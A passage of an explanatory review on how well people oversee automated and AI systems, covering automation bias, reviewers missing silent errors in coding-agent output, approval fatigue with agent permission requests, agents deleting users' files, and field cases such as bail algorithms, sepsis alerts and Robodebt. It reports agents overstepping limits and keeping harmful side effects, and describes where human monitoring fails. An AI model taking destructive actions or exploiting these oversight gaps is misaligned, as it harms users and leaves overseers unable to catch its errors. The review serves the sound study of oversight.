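Participants without AI easily handled the cases that were hardest for the machine. Morey and colleagues had expected the strengths of people and the machine to complement each other, and in the unaided results they did. But when participants were shown the machine's misleading predictions on these cases, they lost their advantage. This is a worse problem than a weakness that people and the machine share, because participants could see what the machine had missed and then discounted it.

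Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not blame laziness for this automation bias, which occurred while participants were still trying to judge for themselves.

#### Good on average, until the mix changes

A test that averages over all cases can easily miss this. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60% from accurate predictions and a loss of 108% from misleading ones. If unaided performance is the same on every case and one prediction in ten is misleading, AI improves performance by about 43% on average. If a shift makes half of the predictions misleading, AI lowers average performance by 24%. The gains and losses cancel when about 36% are misleading.

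The break-even point is probably lower, because participants working without AI did unusually well on the cases the machine got wrong, which left more room for its errors to lower their performance. However, the published percentages describe the best and worst predictions, and most predictions fall between them. The experimenters also chose the cases, so the results show how people respond to misleading predictions, not how often they would encounter them. Nearly all participants were students. Licensed nurses might do better, although Morey and colleagues say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

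In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes with help from automated cues of varying reliability. When the task was hard, they were more likely to seek the machine's help and were more influenced by it. They also worked less efficiently with invalid cues than with valid ones. Sorting shapes is very different from intensive care, but relying more on automation when a task is hard is bad for oversight. If snow makes a street harder for both a robot and a worker to interpret, the worker could rely more on the robot just when it has become less reliable.

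### Explanations, feedback and independent judgement

In the nursing experiment, explaining the predictions with notes on the relevant data did not significantly help people tell good advice from bad. The notes on their own had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions, so highlighting data can mislead people too. Across the 106 pooled experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence.

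Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the experiments rarely gave participants much chance to learn how to use explanations. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. The typical study had a single session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback to any group.

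An explanation is hard to use without feedback. Suppose an aid flags a hotel review as fake because it mentions the lobby twice. Unless readers later learn which reviews were fake, they cannot work out whether that is a good reason and can only decide whether it sounds convincing.

The pooled results fit this account. The values below compare the combination with the better of person and machine.

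| Condition | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the loss from explanations without feedback is clear among these results. The gain from combining explanations with feedback rests on 24 measurements, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could come from some other feature of the studies that gave feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other study characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the effects did not change. They say that experiments would have to vary feedback directly to establish the cause.

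Even if feedback works, what people learn from it may mislead them after a shift. In three studies with data on every decision, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Siding with the AI raises accuracy as long as the AI stays better. Over several hundred summer deliveries, a worker may correctly learn that the robot is nearly always right, but that is a poor guide to its performance in January. The worker needs practice on the robot's failures, including failures in conditions like those expected later.

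Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory, where an experimenter can show the right answer a second after a participant responds. In real oversight, the outcome may arrive after weeks or not at all, and when a reviewer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

#### Judging before seeing the answer

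Another proposed remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. The nursing results suggest this could help, because participants who never saw a prediction did well on the cases where predictions misled the others. But Morey and colleagues did not include a group that rated each patient before seeing the prediction, so their experiment can't show whether participants would have kept their initial judgement once they saw the prediction.

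The evidence is better for keeping the person's and the machine's judgements entirely separate. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have often found that a statistical formula combining independent judgements from a person and a machine outperforms both. But the formula determines the final judgement in those studies, so they don't show that someone who writes down a judgement, then sees the machine disagree, will know which of the two to keep.

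Judging first also means doing the whole job again, which limits where it can be used. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. These are impressions from workshops, not catch rates, but they suggest that an overseer who must repeat all of the machine's work under time pressure may soon look for a shortcut, and the easiest is to accept the machine's answer.

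### Errors that end with the trial

The experiments measure how people respond to a machine's error, but they mostly prevent the error from spreading. In the 1992 flight simulator, the program corrected any malfunction that went unnoticed for ten seconds. A nurse's wrong rating of a historical case affected neither the patient's treatment nor the next case. In takeover studies, takeover time is measured only until the driver first acts. One therefore has to infer how a missed error affects later decisions.

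An error that persists gives a person more chances to notice it. If a worker has a 50% chance of spotting a lost robot at each step, and the chances are independent, the worker will have spotted it 87.5% of the time after three steps. But a worker who accepted the wrong turning may accept everything that follows from it, and in the extreme case the figure stays at 50% however many steps follow. The nursing experiment, in which a wrong prediction changed how people saw the evidence, makes this second possibility seem more worrying. A flight simulator study that left missed malfunctions in place and let them cause others could distinguish these possibilities.

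Planted errors also occur far more often than failures in most machines that people trust with dangerous work. Even the better routine in the flight simulator failed about once every five minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still be a problem with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test it. Participants in such studies know that they are being watched and that errors are likely, which should keep them alert. They also know that nobody will be hurt if they miss one, which may make them less alert. The size of either effect is unknown, so a catch rate of 80% in a two-hour experiment is weak evidence of how many errors the same person would catch in the third month of a job where nothing has gone wrong yet.

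## Studies of people overseeing software agents

People overseeing software agents often have to judge finished work they did not write, such as a page of code. Much of the research on how they do this consists of interviews, surveys and usage logs. These record what people say they check or which buttons they press, but not what share of errors they catch.

### Planted errors in an agent's code

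In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. In each, the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to run automatic checks and get a pass before handing the function over. The researchers told them these checks covered only basic functionality.

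Each person received code in six tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had a silent error that the checks missed in two, and had a visible error in the other two. The visible errors made the checks fail and triggered a comment explaining the problem.

Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent errors (39%), with one of the 72 results missing. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was about 4 whether or not they had repaired the error. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

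The catch rate varied greatly between errors. In one task, the agent had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but its code also merged classes that ran back to back, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one. Only one of 12 people repaired this. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 repaired it. The 39% is an average over six errors that the researchers chose, so six others could easily give a different figure.

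Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

#### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code in some way beyond the compulsory test, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. The table shows how far they got in the 43 tasks where they failed to repair the error.

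| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Also checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that exposed the error | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not repair it | 4 |

Participants in the billing task could have found the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which would have produced a balance other than zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have revealed it, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible test. Choosing the refund test requires an idea of what might be wrong, which is harder to form about code someone else wrote.

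Asking people how thoroughly they had checked might have helped a little to identify the bad reviews, but asking how sure they were would not have. The sixteen participants who repaired one silent error and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they repaired the error. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks, but not for comparing different people.

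After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The catch rate then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. About as many people made extra checks as before, but they recognised the error more often. This fits the idea that reviewers need feedback to improve. However, every participant received the results, so practice could also explain the gain. One participant said seeing the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, which ordinary work may not do.

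### What a visible failure changes

When the automatic checks failed, participants knew that the code was wrong, had a comment pointing to the fault, and could not hand the function over until the checks passed. With a silent error, they first had to suspect that something was wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. When the next task contained a silent error, participants repaired it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they repaired the error in one of 11 cases (9%). A single success may be enough to end the extra care.

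The second figure comes from only six people, and one more repair would have doubled it. The same person usually contributed two of the 11 tasks, so the tasks were not independent. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true catch rate from below 1% to about 41%. A statistical test of the difference between the two figures, which allowed for the repeated participants, gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but the researchers call the finding only suggestive.

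The other results make it less likely that attention simply faded. Participants repaired 39% of silent errors that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. (The two groups above add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so the published counts seem to differ by one task.) If the extra care had only worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Perhaps a success after a repaired failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, or perhaps the low rate arose by chance in a small group. An experiment that varied the number of correct tasks in between could help distinguish these explanations.

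In ordinary use, checking more carefully for a short time after a visible error would catch few silent ones. If an agent makes one mistake in a hundred steps, a silent error will seldom come directly after a visible one unless the visible one caused it.

### From one function to a hundred steps

With a catch rate of 39%, the formula for a reviewed task of 100 steps and a step error rate of 1% gives a success rate of

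$$\bigl(1 - 0.01 \times (1 - 0.39)\bigr)^{100} \approx 54\%$$

compared with 37% without review. With the 8% catch rate from the class-merging task, success would rise only to 40%. With the 75% from the billing task it would reach 78%.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the experiment differed from a 100-step task. Participants spent an average of nearly eight minutes on each function with a silent error. At that pace, reviewing 100 steps would take about 13 hours, and a reviewer with less time would probably catch fewer errors. Four of the six functions contained an error, whereas the formula uses a rate of one in a hundred, and people may check less when errors are rare. But a real agent also makes visible errors, which are easier to catch.

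The formula also leaves out error propagation. In real software, later code may depend on the faulty function, which could make a missed error either easier to notice or harder to remove.

### What developers say they do

Interviews can show when people check an agent and what they rely on, but not how many errors they find. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

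The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it act, and reviewing the result. They discussed reviewing the most and rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not apply to longer runs.

When reviewing finished work, developers often used substitutes for reading the code. Some judged it by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. These shortcuts save a lot of time, and one developer pointed out that good tests could make reading the code unnecessary. But passing tests do not reveal the kind of silent errors found in the programming experiment.

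Some developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding the code reasonable. Another gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, which is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes. If a task is also unfamiliar to the agent, greater trust from developers who know less removes scrutiny where errors are more likely. None of the developer studies compared oversight of the same agent in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

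#### Answering permission requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer to some questions.

| Statement about permission requests | Share of respondents |
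|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 48% |
| I skim them | 34% |
| I approve by default | 21% |
| I have become less careful over time | 34% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |

One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there were too many requests to go through. When a person answers many harmless requests, approving them can become a habit, which researchers call *approval fatigue*.

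Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Treating requests differently is a sensible way to divide limited attention, provided that people can recognise a dangerous request. Their confidence in their understanding of agents is a poor guide to whether they have this ability. Although 73% said that they fully understood how agents behaved, 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

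Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not represent developers in general. People may also overstate how carefully they read, so the true share who grew careless is probably higher than the 34% who admitted it.

### What usage logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs, which do not rely on people's memory, to study how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

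The share of sessions in which users approved every action automatically also grew with experience, from about 20% among new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that beginners tend to approve each action in advance, while experienced users more often let the agent work and step in when they see a reason.

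That explanation is plausible, but the logs are not enough to establish that experienced users oversee the agent better. Users who have switched off approval requests can no longer refuse a bad action when asked and can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

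An interruption could prevent a disaster, correct a misunderstanding or stop an agent that was doing well. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would have to count the errors in the turns that users did not interrupt.

The same problem applies to approval rates. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among Claude Code users. If 93% of requests were harmless, perfect reviewers would approve 93%, but so would reviewers who refused the wrong 7%. The figure is consistent with approval fatigue but does not prove it.

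Such logs are also unlikely to settle whether long use of agents makes people worse overseers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does, because people who delegate their work get less practice in the skills they need to check it. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the agent's work. They argue from other research, and Passi also co-wrote the interview study of 17 developers, so the two papers are not fully independent. In the programming experiment, people with more experience of agents caught neither more nor fewer errors, but a single session with 36 people could miss a gradual decline.

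### Damage that people had approved

Reports of damage show how review can fail, but not how often it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

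User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not give enough information for a sound decision. Some reports involved both. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but does not show what the code will do. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command treated the tilde as shorthand for that directory.

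A person could read a request to approve a command attentively and still answer it wrongly, because they may not know what the command will change. Sending fewer requests might reduce fatigue, but it would not give them that information.

Other failures were more common. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports. The software that runs its commands contributed to 218, often because the software's safeguards were easy to get around. For instance, blocking one deletion command leaves many other ways to delete a file.

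Nobody can calculate a catch rate from the 290 reports, because people seldom publish an account of a harmful request they refused, and the number of agent sessions the reports came from is unknown. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all of them and reviewed its work, so the exact counts also depend on some difficult judgements about causes.

The reports show why the timing of human intervention matters, since noticing damage immediately is of little use if it can't be undone, as when the only copy of a file is deleted. Among the 207 reports of harm or possible attacks, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the problem immediately, but 40% of cases where the chances of recovery were known involved some permanent loss.

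### Fewer checks in better places

Zhong and colleagues propose making most changes reversible, so that people don't have to approve each one. They built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. The agent can see and undo what each command changed. The system prompts a person for approval before certain sensitive actions, such as reading a secret key, because disclosing a secret cannot be undone.

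Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent judged that the changes served its goal, but they stayed separate from the original files and a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it (99%) and needed less input from users. These results support asking users to confirm only actions that cannot be undone. The tests did not measure how many people would notice the three remaining changes in a final review, where a harmful change may look like useful work to the reviewer too.

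Setting rules in advance is another way to reduce requests, but it does not necessarily make people safer. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote their own rules. Those who wrote rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. They had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Across the experiment, people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the instructions.

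In another experiment, 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end. Confirming work earlier gives errors less time to spread, but this preference does not show that people will catch them.

Undoing changes also cannot repair a bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to save 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Checking the plan before work starts could prevent some of these failures. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers already put considerable effort into this, but the study did not measure how many errors it prevented. An agent may also not follow a correct plan, so somebody still has to check the result.

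People can close part of that gap by interrupting an agent when it departs from the plan, which doesn't require them to approve every step. But one of the developers found that redirecting an agent after a mistake seldom worked, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Someone may still need to undo the first agent's changes before the second attempt, because otherwise they will carry over into the new run.

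How much human review an organisation needs depends on its reliability target as well as on the agent. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method that compares rules for sending an agent's cases to people and selects the cheapest one that reaches a required level of reliability, which is 76% in the paper's comparison. The method accounts for whether the agent's wrong cases reach a person and how much the review costs.

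The share of errors that reviewers fix can matter just as much. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 cases right, and the organisation wants 76. If reviewers fix every error they see, the agent needs to send them only 16 of its 40 wrong cases, along with any correct ones it cannot distinguish from them. If they fix 39%, as the programmers did with silent errors, they need to see all 40 to correct about 16, and the organisation will barely reach its target even if they review every case.

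## Field studies of professionals who can override a machine

Records of ordinary work rarely show how many of a machine's errors people catch, because nobody has marked which of its outputs were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-welfare staff wrong risk scores in 2016 and 2017. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been, which allowed them to identify the wrong ones.

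### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

People call the county's hotline when they suspect child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a statistical tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records of a family's contact with child welfare, benefits, criminal justice and health services. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory". A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

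The fault made the tool's database queries return zeros for some inputs, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct inputs. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off.

They then compared cases with the same displayed score. If workers had simply followed the display, they would have investigated the same share of these cases whether or not the score was right. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The findings of the investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores in this band led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

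Even large underestimates seem to have done little harm. Workers investigated cases that should have been labeled "mandatory" at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

The workers had paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, up from 58%.

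#### Why the workers could correct the score

Call workers still heard the caller's account and could open the original records, where the family's history was intact. They had also learned to decide from these sources before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably both helped, but they could not vary either. They leave open whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

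A worker could correct a case without noticing the tool's error. Someone who had just read about four earlier referrals might send an investigator without asking why the score was only 12. The result for that family is the same as if the worker had noticed, but the organisation is worse off because the fault continues to affect other cases. The tool displayed a score but none of the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

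Workers corrected overestimates less well, and mainly in the highest band of scores. When the tool wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases that carried the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this surprising and do not explain it, but there are some plausible reasons. Part of the mismatch between scores came from facts that changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, which workers could not have known in advance. It is also easier to notice an alarming entry in a file than to be confident that nothing alarming is missing. Finally, workers probably see a needless visit as a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

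The direction of the errors that people resist can vary. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where judges given mistaken recommendations for violent offences tended to accept those that were too lenient but discounted those that were too harsh.

The Allegheny study measured errors against the tool's own corrected prediction, so it is good evidence that people can undo a malfunction, but it can't show whether they improve on a tool that is working properly.

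### Judges who overrule a working algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention, but the judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

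A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated safest.

Some of those 80 would have been people the judge detained, and nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed a court date, so the researchers estimated this from differences between judges. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so their defendants are similar on average, and some judges release nearly everyone. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates and extended the line to 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant went free. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score.

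At the same release rate, 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the algorithm would have had. The average increase was 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants, so the people they detained were, if anything, slightly less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

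The 69% is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% is more reliable, with a standard error of 6 points, and the share was still at least 87% when the researchers relied less on extrapolation. It was 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges' results don't seem to come from a greater concern about serious crimes. The later journal version by Angelova and colleagues gives the same 90% and 10% split.

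#### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. Estimates for single judges were too noisy to identify them reliably, so the researchers compared a group of likely better judges with the rest. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm for the better group and 3.5 points higher for the others. Sorting judges by their results exaggerates the gap, because some judges in the better group were lucky. But judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the whole gap.

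The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They used the information that the algorithm also had in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked:

- The weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were readier to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct.
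- They relied more on bail payments. The better judges more often imposed conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems.
- After a hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not measurably change.

Years of experience, political affiliation and a background as a prosecutor made no detectable difference, though with 62 judges a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

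The judges also had less to add than the call workers did. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report listed the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts, so the judges had little information that the algorithm lacked. They also got poor feedback, because when a released defendant came back to court on a new charge, the case usually went to a different judge.

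A follow-up study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges under the added public pressure of re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates barely changed.

Recommendations can also influence judges independently of the risk score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases somebody on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong. If so, judges would be slow to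 resist an algorithm whose advice had become worse.

Neither the Allegheny fault nor the bail study involved a change in the population. The sepsis alarms in American hospitals did.

### A sepsis alarm when the patients change

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used hospital records system, repeatedly scores patients' risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Staff can ignore an alert or treat a patient who didn't trigger one.

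The first version did badly in independent tests. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than one without, compared with 50% for guessing.

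The model's *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases for which it raised an alert, was 33%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, it would raise roughly 190 alerts, of which 23 would be correct, and miss 47 cases. A nurse who checked every alert would catch at most a third of the cases this way and would have to find the rest unaided.

Epic had reported much better results for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to how Epic defined the onset of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

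An alert can also come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model raised an alert at some point in 41% of the visits that involved sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window around the illness was only 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts gave no advance notice.

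Some of the sepsis model's apparent skill may have come from doctors. The first version counted antibiotics among its predictors, and a doctor who prescribes them often already suspects an infection. When researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). An alarm that depends on a doctor's suspicions is least likely to go off when the doctor has missed something.

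#### The first weeks of COVID-19

Within weeks, the pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
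| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and so had fewer healthy patients. This can't explain all of it. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have come to only 14%, so the alerts beyond that were additional.

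The study did not measure whether the additional alerts were correct. COVID-19 patients were often very ill, and many may have met the definition of sepsis. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so a correct alert could still lead staff to follow the wrong procedure.

At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. This was a form of human oversight, although nobody corrected individual predictions. The nurses noticed a change in how the alarm behaved overall, which is much easier to see than an error in one patient's score. Switching off the alerts removed the correct ones as well as the false ones, but the hospital may not have lost much, because the alarm's sensitivity was only about a third before the pandemic.

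#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each site trains it on local data, using clinical criteria for sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, but its performance varied a great deal between sites.

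| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold that catches 60% of scored cases | Correct alerts at that threshold | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Copying another hospital's settings could therefore be harmful. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases it caught at 14. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before the blood count that the model needs. The study left them out, and including them lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

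The new version gives staff more information they did not already have. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the site. But staff would still have to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, which reduces the work but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The study did not test whether the alerts improved survival.

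The model's good reputation also depends partly on how researchers score it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an area under the curve of 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the current score.

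### Robodebt and the removal of review

In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government removed a human check that had been working. The scheme was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a total for the year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that, before the scheme, staff investigated when the two sets of records disagreed and could obtain payslips from employers. Under the scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the department instead asked the recipient to explain the difference, usually online. If the recipient did not supply the details, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

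Suppose a woman has no income for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. She reports everything correctly, but her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so it looks as though she concealed A$13,000 while unemployed. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are common among those who move on and off benefits.

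When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

An employee with the woman's payslips would have seen at once that she owed nothing. Under the scheme she had to prove this herself, sometimes with documents several years old. She had the necessary information but no power to stop the calculation. A false debt could also cause other harm, such as a visit from a debt collector or the loss of a tax refund.

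Restoring review of individual cases would not have fixed every problem with Robodebt, because the averaging rule itself was unlawful and a clerk may apply an unlawful rule without error. The rule was a deliberate policy, and the Commission found that officials had received legal advice against it before the scheme began. Robodebt is also weak evidence about the share of errors that reviewers catch, since nobody ran the old and new procedures on the same cases.

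### Detection after routine AI use

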